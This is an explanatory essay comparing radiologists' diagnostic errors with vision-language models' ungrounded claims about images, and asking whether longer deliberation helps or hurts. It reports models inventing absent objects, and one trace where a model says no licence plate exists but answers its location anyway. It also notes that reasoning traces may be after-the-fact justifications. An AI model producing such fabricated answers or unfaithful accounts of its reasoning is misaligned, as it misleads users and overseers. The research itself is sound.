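# Longer deliberation and contact with the evidence, in clinicians and in AI models

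## What perceptual and cognitive errors are, and how a model reasons about an image

Researchers have long studied diagnostic error in radiology, the branch of medicine in which doctors interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images of the body. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday error rate at 3–5% of the studies that radiologists report. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*, put it at about 30% among images that contain an abnormality. Research on similar failures in vision-language models, AI models that take images and text and produce text, is much newer. Clinicians and models both make statements about evidence, such as an image, a patient or a document, and those statements sometimes go beyond what the evidence shows. Researchers in both fields have asked whether thinking for longer corrects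 this or makes it worse.

Zhang and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man who had repeated CT scans after surgery for colon cancer. The radiologist found a small nodule in the lower lobe of his left lung, compared it only with the previous scan, and reported no change. The full series of scans showed the nodule growing gradually, and later imaging confirmed that it was a metastasis, a deposit of the original cancer.

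In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-Plus a photograph of a person sitting on a bench with a folded newspaper and asked whether the magazine was mainly in the upper or lower half of the picture. There was no magazine. In its reasoning before the answer, the model first wrote that the paper looked like "a newspaper or a large magazine". A few lines later it was working out where "the magazine" was on the person's lap, and it answered that it was in the lower half.

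The radiologist found the nodule, and the model described the paper more or less correctly, but both then misidentified what they had seen. The radiologist treated one earlier scan as representative of the whole series, and the model relied on a word from the question instead of the object in the picture.

### Missing an abnormality and misjudging one

Radiologists sort their mistakes into two broad kinds. In a perceptual error, the reader fails to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. In a cognitive error, the reader notices the abnormality but misinterprets or wrongly dismisses it, as happened with the growing nodule. Brady classes 60–80% of errors as perceptual and 20–40% as cognitive, and Zhang and colleagues repeat both ranges. Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, gives a wider range of 48–80% for perceptual errors.

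These shares rest largely on case reviews, in which radiologists go back over examinations that turned out badly and assign each mistake a cause. Renfrew and co-authors published an influential one in 1992, covering 182 cases from the problem case conferences of an American university hospital. Their commonest categories were under-reading, where the abnormality was visible and the report left it out, and faulty reasoning. Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, revised and enlarged that scheme, and Zhang and colleagues cite their work for the two ranges. As Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, recount, two radiologists went through 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses from the years 2002 to 2010. They counted 1,269 errors, about two per examination, and sorted them into twelve types. Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *The ins and outs of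 errors in oncology imaging*, later regrouped the types by the stage at which the reading failed. The types that made up at least 1% of the errors were:

| Type of error | What happened | Share | Stage, per Iannessi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The report left out a visible abnormality | 42% | Detection |
| Satisfaction of search | The reader found one abnormality and missed another | 22% | Detection |
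| Faulty reasoning | The reader noticed the abnormality and gave it the wrong cause | 9% | Characterisation |
| Location | The abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last slice | 7% | Data |
| Satisfaction of report | The reader relied uncritically on an earlier report | 6% | Detection |
| Prior examination | The reader did not consult earlier images | 5% | Data |
| Lack of knowledge | The reader noticed the abnormality but did not know what it meant | 3% | Characterisation |
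| History | The clinical history was wrong or incomplete | 2% | Data |
| Technique | The limits of the examination hid the abnormality | 2% | Data |
| Over-reading | The reader gave something harmless too much weight | 1% | Characterisation |

Under this grouping, 70% of the errors are failures to detect and 13% are failures to characterise. Zhang and colleagues instead count location errors as perceptual, and both neglect of earlier examinations and over-reliance on earlier reports as cognitive. Their classification gives 71% perceptual and 24% cognitive errors from the same table, which is within the usual ranges. The choice of classification therefore barely changes the perceptual share but nearly doubles the cognitive share.

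Hindsight is a more serious worry. The reviewer of an old scan knows that there was a cancer and often knows where. Pesapane and colleagues compare this to the children's book *Where is Wally?*, in which Wally is hard to find until you know where he is. A 1993 study by Harvey and co-authors, which Brady lists, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Reviewers identified signs of carcinoma in 41% of earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer when reading blind, and in 75% when they knew what had been found since. A case review also includes only the errors that somebody discovered, so its percentages apply to known errors, not to radiology as a whole.

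The worst limitation for this subject is that the reviewer usually has only the report. If the report does not mention a nodule, the radiologist may never have looked at it, or may have studied it for some time and decided it was a blood vessel. The term "under-reading" covers both cases. Asking the radiologist would not reliably settle which one happened. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which people searched a scene and then tried to recall where they had just looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

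### Search, recognition and decision errors

Harold Kundel, a radiologist, and his colleagues recorded eye movements and divided misses into three types according to dwell time, meaning how long the eyes rest on one region of an image. In a search error, the eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the reader noticed anything of interest. In a decision error, the eyes stay long enough for recognition, or keep coming back, but the reader still does not report the abnormality. Taylor includes in this last type cases where the radiologist "actively dismisses the finding".

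The line between a brief and a long gaze is a convention. In *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Brunyé and colleagues (2019) summarise early chest X-ray work that set it at 600 milliseconds within 2.8 degrees of the nodule and found that decision errors were the largest group. Taylor gives a threshold of 0.48 seconds. In *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, Adamo and colleagues (2021) object to any single cut-off because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. For example, 700 milliseconds might be ample for a fracture but too short for a faint nodule.

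Looking at an abnormality for a long time also doesn't prove that a radiologist made a conscious judgment about it. *Human Error In Radiology*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports work by Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues, who found that radiologists had looked at abnormalities, sometimes several times, without being aware of them. "Decision error" is therefore inferred from where the eyes went, and it groups readers who considered a nodule with readers whose eyes only lingered on it.

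Taylor lists decision errors under perceptual error, as do Zhang and colleagues. By the definitions above, though, rejecting a nodule after noticing and considering it is a cognitive error. If unreported rejections are at all common, case reviewers count some of them as misses, and the true share of cognitive errors is higher than 20–40%. Krupinski's findings make it hard to say how much higher.

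### Premature closure and satisfaction of search

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before fully considering the evidence. In *Bias in Radiology*, Busby, Courtier and Glastonbury (2018) call it the most common type of cognitive error in clinical medicine. They illustrate it with the case of a 17-year-old boy who had a fever of unknown origin. His chest CT showed pneumonia and his doctors started antibiotics, but the fever continued. Radiologists at a second institution reviewed the images and noticed that the disease had also eroded his ribs. The diagnosis became tuberculosis, which the first evaluation had not considered.

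The ribs are an example of satisfaction of search, which means missing a further abnormality after finding a first one. Taylor reports a study of bone X-rays with several abnormalities each, in which readers detected the first about 78% of the time and the second and third only about 40% of the time. The later ones may have been harder to see. Wu and Wolfe's definition avoids that objection because it compares how often readers report a given abnormality when another is present with how often they report it when it is the only one in the image. Satisfaction of search means they report it less often when another is present. Wu and Wolfe also warn that the name is misleading, because it comes from an early theory that readers feel satisfied with the first discovery and stop looking. Later research went against that theory, and in several studies the readers' eyes did reach the second abnormality.

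Satisfaction of report, at 6% in the table, has a close parallel in models. Busby and colleagues describe a 65-year-old woman with a dense area on her mammogram where a surgeon had once removed a lump. Reports from the previous two years called it scarring, and radiologists had relied on those reports instead of the image. The dense area was recurrent cancer. Comparison with a much older mammogram, which showed the original scar, helped to establish that it was new.

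### How a vision-language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or part of one. To let such a model handle pictures, engineers add a component that divides an image into small patches and turns the patches into lists of numbers in the format that the model uses for words. These are the image tokens. They go into the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question, and the model then writes its output one token at a time. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, write a single step as:

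yₜ ~ p( · | v, q, y₍<ₜ₎ )

Here v is the image, q is the question, and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything the model has written so far. The model uses these to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token yₜ based on those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

Attention connects each new token to the earlier ones. At each step the model computes weights over the earlier tokens and draws more on those with larger weights. These tokens include the image tokens, the question and the model's own earlier words. Training may teach a model to favour one source, but the arithmetic itself does not rank a patch of the photograph above a phrase the model wrote ten lines ago. Once the model has written "magazine", that word is input for every later step.

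Many current models write at length before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and an answer without one is called a direct answer. The same mechanism produces both, but a model at the end of a long trace may have hundreds or thousands of tokens of its own text to draw on, while a model answering directly has few. The number of image tokens stays the same as the trace grows, except in systems that can add more by cropping or enlarging part of the picture.

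A model's attention to parts of an image can be compared to a radiologist's gaze. Wang and colleagues measured attention to the patches containing the real object (the newspaper, in the example above) for 50 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same image. One question asked whether the absent lookalike was in the picture, and the other assumed it was there and asked where. Average attention to those patches while the model wrote its answer was 17.4% higher for the second question. So a model can draw on the right part of an image and still misname the object, much as a radiologist can look at a nodule and not report it. Attention weights show where information came from but not how the model used it.

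### Language priors and ungrounded claims

A model that has learned from huge amounts of text has a language prior, which is what it would expect an image to show based on text alone. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests the effect of this prior using photographs with an essential part of an object edited out. Qwen 3.5 Flash reported the missing part as visible in 51.7% of trials and correctly reported it as not visible in 47.5%. *MIRAGE* (2026) withholds the image altogether. For every model and benchmark tested, accuracy without the image was greater than the additional accuracy gained by including it.

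Expectations can help a radiologist interpret an image. Iannessi and colleagues describe a radiologist's judgement with Bayes' rule, p(H|D) ∝ p(D|H) × p(H). The plausibility of a diagnosis H given the image D depends on how well the diagnosis would explain the image, p(D|H), and how likely the diagnosis was beforehand, p(H). For example, a shadow in the lung of a coughing patient with known cancer can be a metastasis or an inflammation. The image alone may not distinguish the two, and a radiologist who ignored the history would do worse. The problem arises when a reasoner bases a conclusion on p(H) alone but presents it as something the image shows.

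An ungrounded claim is a statement that is presented as based on the evidence but that the evidence does not support. Research on models mostly calls this "hallucination", and uses "object hallucination" for descriptions of things absent from the picture. An ungrounded claim can be true, as when a model with no image guesses well. It can also appear partway through a trace that ends in the right answer, so *Journey Before Destination* (2025) treats whether each step is grounded as a separate question from whether the answer is correct. The paper also cautions that a trace may be a justification composed after the fact, with the answer coming from elsewhere in the model. A trace is therefore weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than it seems, much like a radiologist's recollection of where he or she looked.

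Ungrounded claims can enter at different points. In an example from *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the model LLaVA described a bench in a photograph of a skateboarder, though there was no bench in it. The researchers had trained a simple classifier to estimate object probabilities from the model's internal state, and it already gave a high probability of a bench at some of the image tokens, so the error seems to have begun in the first reading of the picture. In another trace, from Wang and colleagues, the ungrounded claim entered later. Asked which side of a street sign the licence plate was on, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote, "I'm confident there is no license plate. But I have to answer the question." It then considered which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for a plate, and answered that the plate was on the right.

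Radiology's error classifications are mostly about omissions, with over-reading at 1% in Kim and Mansfield's series, whereas tests of models are mostly about additions. The difference is smaller than it seems, because a radiologist who misses or misjudges something usually goes on to write a positive statement such as "no change", which is also an ungrounded claim. Still, a result about invented magazines does not apply to missed nodules without further argument.

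Deliberation is the time or the number of words that a reasoner spends between first meeting the evidence and giving an answer. When does more deliberation weaken the link between the evidence and the answer? Busby and colleagues express the traditional expectation that slow, analytical thinking is most likely to lead to the correct diagnosis. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, found that models trained to reason make more ungrounded claims about images than the models they were built from. The question is hard to answer partly because a reasoner can spend extra time either on re-examination, which means going back to the evidence itself, or on going over what it has already noted, and measuring time or counting tokens does not distinguish them.

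## Four explanations of why longer thinking could go with more error

If a radiologist or a model makes the most mistakes on the cases that take longest, that pattern could have several different causes. Under the difficulty explanation, hard cases cause both the long thinking and the errors, so the thinking is not to blame. Under the lost-detail explanation, the reasoner works from its own summary, which omits or distorts part of the evidence. Under the early-commitment explanation, the reasoner settles on a conclusion early and uses further thinking to defend it. Under the weak-first-look explanation, the reasoner misreads the evidence at the start and builds on that mistake as it keeps thinking.

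More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case, but they lead to different advice. If difficulty is the only explanation, a doctor gains nothing by stopping early. If the summary is poor, the doctor should look at the scan again. If the first look was poor because the doctor did not know what to look for, a second look by the same doctor may not help much.

### Hard cases take longer anyway

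*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wang and co-authors, who tested reasoning models on hard benchmarks, including problems from a mathematics competition. Wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and contained 418% more switches between lines of thought. These counts cannot show why the answers were wrong. A model that cannot solve a problem may try one approach after another, and it would have failed even if it had stopped early.

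*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this in medicine, where competing diagnoses prolong the reasoning. A doctor who goes back and forth between two plausible diagnoses takes longer and is also more likely to settle on the wrong one.

Difficulty is a sensible default explanation until researchers vary the length of thinking on the same cases. For models, though, it cannot fully explain the link between longer thinking and error. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites reasoning models that wrote tens or hundreds of times more than other models on trivial problems, for very little gain, so the length of a trace is a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides stronger evidence. On questions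 about what other people believe or want, long deliberation went with failure, and capping the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. A cap does not make a question easier, so the extra tokens probably caused some of the failures. These were language tasks, however, so the result does not show that longer thinking makes a model lose track of an image.

### Detail that a description leaves out

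Putting something into words can harm a later judgement about it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery, then asked some to describe the robber and others to list US states and their capitals. The people who had described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up.

Other psychologists sometimes struggled to repeat it. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) presents two large sets of replications whose plans the laboratories had registered in advance. When participants described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, they were 4% less likely than the control group to pick him. When they waited 20 minutes before describing him and saw the line-up straight afterwards, they were 16% less likely. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, adds that describing the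 robber made people fail to pick him out more often but, unlike in the original experiments, did not make them accuse innocent people more often.

So the effect is real but smaller than first reported, and lost detail may not be its cause. If a description permanently replaced the memory of a face, a 20-minute wait before the line-up should not have restored it. Schooler discusses another possibility, that describing a face leads people to examine it feature by feature, and they then use this unsuitable method at the line-up. The replications cannot show which explanation is right because they changed the intervals before and after the description at the same time.

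An invented example shows how a summary can nevertheless limit accuracy. Suppose that a nodule can be in the left or the right lung and can have one of four sizes, and that all eight combinations are equally likely. Knowing which combination is present takes 3 bits of information. A reader writes down the side and either "small", for the two lower sizes, or "large", for the two upper ones. That description separates only four cases, so it carries 2 bits. If the reader then puts the image away and somebody asks for the exact size, the best possible answer is right half the time, even after an hour of thought. In general, if an answer A depends on an image X only through a description D, then

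I(X; A) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The answer can carry no more information about the image than the description does. In the example, a nodule that grew from the smallest size to the next would be "small" in two successive reports, and anyone who compared the reports would find no change.

The loss does no harm if the question is about something the description kept, such as which lung the nodule is in. The limit also holds only while the reasoner relies on the description alone. A radiologist can look at the screen again. A model still has its image tokens, so the limit applies to it only to the extent that it has stopped using them.

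Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted the face experiment to test vision-language models. They generated 500 problems, each with a picture of a face and five candidates, one of whom was the same person. All the faces in a problem had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so describing those features could not tell them apart. Accuracy fell in all six models when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, from 64.0% to 51.2% in GPT-4o and from 97.8% to 94.8% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two weaker models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, and the drop in one of those two was small enough to be chance.

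These models were from 2024. Unlike the witnesses, they did not have to remember a face, because all the pictures were in their input. The result therefore fits the lost-detail explanation only if the models relied on their own descriptions of the pictures while the pictures were still available.

In *GeoReason*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that outlines parts of aerial and satellite images in response to indirect questions, such as where people might go for a sports game or a concert. The model produces a marker token, and a second program turns the internal state of that token into an outline. When the model wrote the marker after its reasoning, its outlines scored 72.8 on average for overlap with the correct area. A version trained to answer without reasoning scored 74.6. The researchers then placed an extra marker in the question, before any reasoning, and made two other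 changes to the training. With these changes, the reasoning model scored 78.6, but it scored 74.1 when they moved the extra marker into the answer.

Reasoning thus helped when the model had already identified the location, as we would expect if the lost-detail explanation were right. However, the final result combined the outlines from both markers, so part of the improvement may have come directly from the early outline rather than from detail that survived the reasoning.

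### Competition for attention

Fan and colleagues attribute the damage to dilution, meaning that a token late in a long trace draws less on the image. The model calculates its attention weights, which add up to 1, from a score sᵢ for each earlier token i:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If every token had the same score, 500 image tokens alongside 100 text tokens would receive 500/600, or 83%, of the attention. After the model had written 2,000 more tokens, the image's share would fall to 500/2,600, or 19%.

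Researchers have measured declines of this kind in real models, but a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that information is lost. Real scores are not equal, and if each image token in the example scored about 3 points higher than each text token, the image's share would return to 83% even after the long trace. Most of the 500 image tokens may also show background, and the few that show the nodule could keep a high weight while the image's total falls.

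Text tokens can also carry image information. When a model processes the words "small nodule" in its own trace, it computes an internal state that depends partly on the image. Later tokens can draw on that state, which may hold more detail than the two words. The early marker in *GeoReason* seems to work like this. In 99.7% of cases, it was among the three prompt tokens that the final marker attended to most, excluding the image and some standard formatting. The limit in the nodule example may therefore be too strict for models, which pass forward more than the written description.

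### Defending an early conclusion

Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that before making a decision, people distort new information in favour of the option they already prefer. This happened both when the experimenters supplied a preference in advance and when people developed one along the way.

Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, looked for the same effect in doctors. They gave 102 physicians three written cases, each with two competing diagnoses. The opening details favoured one diagnosis. The physicians then rated how far each of the neutral details that followed supported either diagnosis. For a baseline, a control group of 36 rated all the details in random order, outside the cases. Compared with the control group, the physicians shifted their ratings towards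 the leading diagnosis, and the shift was larger when they believed in it more strongly. Physicians with more than ten years in practice showed less distortion.

In the third case, Kostopoulou and colleagues added details that pointed away from the first diagnosis, and 56% of the physicians who had leaned towards that diagnosis stayed with it. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the opening details were evidence too. The ratings of neutral details are more worrying, because a physician who counts a neutral detail as support for a diagnosis is making an ungrounded claim, even though the detail itself is right.

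Unlike the physicians in that study, the 148 family physicians in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo, 2016) could choose what to find out. They chose an initial diagnosis, either a common, harmless one or a rare, serious one that the evidence did not rule out, and then requested information one item at a time. Their first choice predicted their final one, and distortion statistically accounted for all of that connection. Physicians who ended with the harmless diagnosis had requested about as many items as those who ended with the serious one, but had interpreted the evidence differently.

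All of this depends on doctors' ratings. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) points out that the usual scale cannot distinguish overrating the leading diagnosis from underrating its rival. The paper also investigates whether newer scales, which separate the two, change the distortion itself.

A larger problem for the early-commitment explanation is that someone who decides early may stop thinking. Al Essa and colleagues gave 58 medical students twelve written cases. A conspicuous but misleading detail at the start of a case cut the average accuracy score from 0.27 to 0.11 and reading time from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. The students were told to work fast and that the first impression is often correct, which may have encouraged them to decide early. Still, early commitment shortened deliberation here. It can explain long and mistaken deliberation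 only when something keeps the reasoner going after the decision, such as a duty to write a full report or, in a model, training that rewards long traces.

Models sometimes keep going in this way. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which one model decides when to search for information or run code. In one example, when the model did not think first, it used a neutral search query and found the answer at once. When it did think first, it formed a strong guess and worded the query to confirm it. In another, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports a related shortcut, in which models worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. Making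 the models reason first and then match their conclusion to the options countered this.

A task from Liu, Geng and colleagues shows how holding on to a rule can slow learning. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles and received feedback after each guess. One feature matched the label for 80% of the vehicles, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. With reasoning, it stalled at about eight correct labels out of ten, the number it would get by relying on the 80% feature. Explicit instructions to match the licence plates removed this disadvantage, so the model could reach the right answers by reasoning but did not do so by default.

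Models can also make the opposite mistake of committing too little to a correct answer. On some trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking sometimes led a model to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one, although it helped on questions about social intent. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites models that discarded correct answers supplied to them and kept thinking.

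### A weak first look

Much writing on diagnostic error uses dual process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, analytical thinking (System 2). *Clinical cognition and diagnostic error* uses the theory to explain how diagnosis fails. Many authors have concluded that errors start in System 1 and that slower thinking corrects them.

Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) reject this in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*. After reviewing research in psychology and clinical medicine, they argue that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking and come from a lack of access to the right knowledge rather than from faulty processing. A doctor who never learned which signs distinguish two rashes will confuse them at a glance and still confuse them after ten minutes of thought. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to training emergency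 doctors and say that research does not support the usual advice to correct biases by switching to analytical thinking.

Some newer evidence also suggests that slow thinking is no safeguard. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, students thought aloud during simulated care, and the researchers found biases in 4.2% of statements reflecting fast thinking and 3.0% of those reflecting slow thinking. But Norman and his co-authors probably discount processing too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute comparably to diagnostic failure.

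Knowledge also seems to protect against bias. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes an experiment in which 62 hospital residents first saw cases that would bring certain diseases to mind and then diagnosed similar-looking cases of other diseases. Residents who knew the distinguishing features better averaged 0.35 biased diagnoses out of a possible four, compared with 0.97 for the others. However, the residents with more knowledge may have differed in other ways too.

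Kim and Mansfield's reviewers attributed 3% of radiology errors to lack of knowledge. This figure is weak evidence against Norman's view, because some of the radiologists who did not report a nodule may not have known how to recognise one.

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about models that answer questions on medical images. It argues that the model first describes the image in words and then relies more and more on those words as it reasons, so an error in the description affects everything that follows.

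Some invented numbers show when this makes reasoning worse than a direct answer. Suppose that a model's description is right 80% of the time. After a right description its answer is correct 95% of the time, and after a wrong one 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

or 82%, which is worse than a direct answer at 85%. If the description is right 95% of the time, the total is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 92%, and reasoning is now clearly better. The two methods break even when the description is right about 85% of the time. The reasoning stage is equally good throughout, so a test that compared only final answers could blame the reasoning for a fault in the description. Rechecking would help as well. If the model went back to the image and recovered from enough of its wrong descriptions to be correct in 60% of those cases, accuracy would be 88% with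 no improvement in the first look.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea by giving models help with the image. On one set of medical questions, the model InternVL3-8B scored 74.0% with direct answers and 68.7% with reasoning. When it was given the coordinates of the relevant region and a description by an expert-level model, it scored 85.1% with direct answers and 85.3% with reasoning. Incorrect coordinates and descriptions severely reduced accuracy with reasoning.

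The description is an imperfect test of the first look because it also replaces a poor summary with a good one and may nearly state the answer. The coordinates are a better test because they show where to look without interpreting what is there. Alone, they added 7.0 points with reasoning and 4.3 without, but the score with reasoning was still slightly lower. Another model, Hulu-Med-7B, still scored more than ten points lower with reasoning when given both the description and the coordinates. A weak first look therefore explains part of the gap in these models, though perhaps not most of it in some of them.

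The researchers also removed the image or replaced it with a black one, and accuracy fell more when the models reasoned than when they didn't. The models had evidently been using the image when they reasoned, so in their case the lost-detail explanation cannot mean that reasoning makes no use of the image.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions when researchers intervene instead of just recording how long people or models think. The table shows the result expected under each explanation if it were the only one at work.

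| Explanation | Longer thinking on the same case | Evidence shown again | Better first look | Earlier conclusion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | No more errors, possibly fewer | Little change | Fewer errors and shorter thinking | Little change |
| Lost detail | More errors about details missing from the summary | Fewer errors | Fewer errors only if the summary improves too | Little change while the summary remains |
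| Early commitment | The same answer with more arguments for it | Little change, because the reasoner interprets the evidence to fit | Fewer errors if the first conclusion changes | Fewer errors |
| Weak first look | More claims built on the same mistake | Little change, because the reasoner misreads it again | Far fewer errors, and longer thinking begins to help | Little change, because the reasoner makes the same mistake again |

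A better first look can reduce errors under all four explanations, so that improvement alone is weak evidence about the cause. Showing the evidence again and removing the conclusion are more informative, because each has a strong effect under only one explanation. A researcher can easily remove a model's conclusion by deleting the sentence from the trace and letting the model continue. The nearest equivalent in radiology is to use a second radiologist who has not seen the first one's report.

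### Where the comparison between clinicians and models is weak

Liu, Geng and colleagues offer the most direct test of whether thinking hurts people and models on the same tasks. They chose six tasks that people do worse when they think in words. Models also did worse on three of them: the faces, the vehicles, and a task of judging whether strings of letters followed a hidden pattern. On the letter strings, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.5% to 64.4%. None of the four explanations fits that result neatly. The model was given the examples as plain text, and the problem may be that both people and models can pick up such patterns without being able to put them into words.

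On the other three tasks the parallel broke down, and the researchers suggest reasons:

- People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o improved with reasoning, from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements, perhaps because its training included a lot of formal logic and the human participants had none.
- People judge the angle at which water reaches the rim of a tilted glass better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Reasoning made no reliable difference to models, which have no experience of moving things.
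- People choose worse between apartments when they deliberate over dozens of facts that they saw for four seconds each. Models had every fact in their input, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest version.

The researchers picked these tasks because people fail at them, so the results cannot show how often reasoning harms models in general. Choosing tasks this way did help them find failures. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning, and none had an average drop as large as the one they found. Psychology is a useful guide to where models might fail, but people and models may fail at the same task for different reasons.

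The most important difference between people and models in reading images is memory. A radiologist who looks away from the screen to dictate is soon working from notes and a fading memory of the image. A model's image tokens stay unchanged, so a detail that a person would have forgotten may still be available to the model but have little influence on the next word.

A model, however, works from the tokens that its image encoder produced, and it cannot recover anything that the encoder discarded. If a nodule of a few millimetres was lost when the encoder converted the scan, paying more attention to the image tokens will not bring it back. A radiologist can get more detail by enlarging that area of the original scan, but a model can do the equivalent only if the system around it lets it crop the image and encode the crop. An experiment that shows a model the evidence again could therefore either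 repeat the old tokens, which may make the image more prominent but adds no evidence, or encode a new crop, which can add detail.

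## What eye tracking and reading times show about clinicians

A radiologist usually keeps the image on the screen while deciding what to report. Researchers can track the radiologist's eyes during that time and check whether the radiologist looked at an abnormality that the report leaves out. They can also time the readings and check whether mistakes are more common in longer ones.

### How an eye tracker sorts missed abnormalities

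An eye tracker shines near-infrared light at the eye, creating a small reflection on the cornea. A camera follows this reflection and the centre of the pupil, and software uses their relative positions to calculate where on the screen the person is looking. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains that the eyes alternate between fixations, which are pauses of about a tenth of a second or more, and fast jumps called saccades. The total duration of the fixations on a region is its dwell time.

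Researchers also have to decide how close to a nodule the gaze must fall to count as looking at it. The 2.8-degree margin in Kundel's early chest X-ray work is about 3.4 cm on a screen 70 cm away, while a typical nodule in such studies is about 1 cm wide. The margin makes sense because people can detect a nodule slightly away from where they are looking. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, observers saw chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, and their detection rate halved when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of gaze.

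Kundel and his colleagues classed about 30% of missed nodules as search errors, 25% as recognition errors and 45% as decision errors. Readers had looked at the nodules in the last two groups, which made up about 70% of those they missed.

The objection to a single dwell-time cut-off affects only how to divide that 70%. Another group later used 1,000 milliseconds instead of Kundel's 600, which would reclassify some of his decision errors as recognition errors. A long gaze may also mean that the reader is struggling to tell what the object is. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues instead asked 20 observers to describe aloud what they were attending to as they read 58 chest X-rays. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, this method classed fewer of the misses as decision errors than a dwell-time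 cut-off did.

### Abnormalities that readers looked at but did not report

Average dwell times do not depend on the cut-off. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) summarises an earlier study by the same group. Radiologists in that study looked for an average of 2.76 seconds at regions with a tumour they reported, 2.44 seconds at regions with a tumour they missed, and 0.51 seconds at tumour-free regions they correctly left unreported.

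Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists as they searched chest X-rays for nodules 5 to 20 mm wide. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, and had looked at 65% of the missed nodules for more than a second.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many of the perceptual errors in case reviews were failures to look. Suppose a reviewer classifies 70 of 100 errors as perceptual, all of them abnormalities missing from the report, and 30 as cognitive. If Kundel's split applied to the 70, about 21 would be search errors, 17 or 18 recognition errors, and 31 or 32 decision errors. If the reader had knowingly rejected the abnormality in every decision error, those errors would count as cognitive, raising the cognitive total to about 62. The real number is probably lower,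 because readers are not always aware of what they have looked at. Even so, the reader would have failed to look in the right place in only about 21 of the 100 cases.

Kundel's split comes from single X-ray images. A CT scan is a stack of many images, so a reader can more easily leave part of it unexamined. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) reviews 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules. It reports a search-error rate of 60% for readers who looked across each CT slice before moving to the next, and 30% for readers who kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling through the stack.

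Radiologists can also look at something in a CT scan without noticing it. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe recount, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists searching for nodules did not notice it. Their gaze had rested on the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds.

### What a long gaze means

*Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection* (Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues, 2006) measured how long observers looked at a spot before reporting a nodule there or leaving it unreported. The observers, including eight radiologists and eight first-year radiography students, searched 120 chest X-rays without a time limit. The table gives cumulative gaze time in seconds.

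| Decision about a spot | Radiologists: half decided within | Radiologists: longest | Students: half decided within | Students: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly left normal tissue unreported | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
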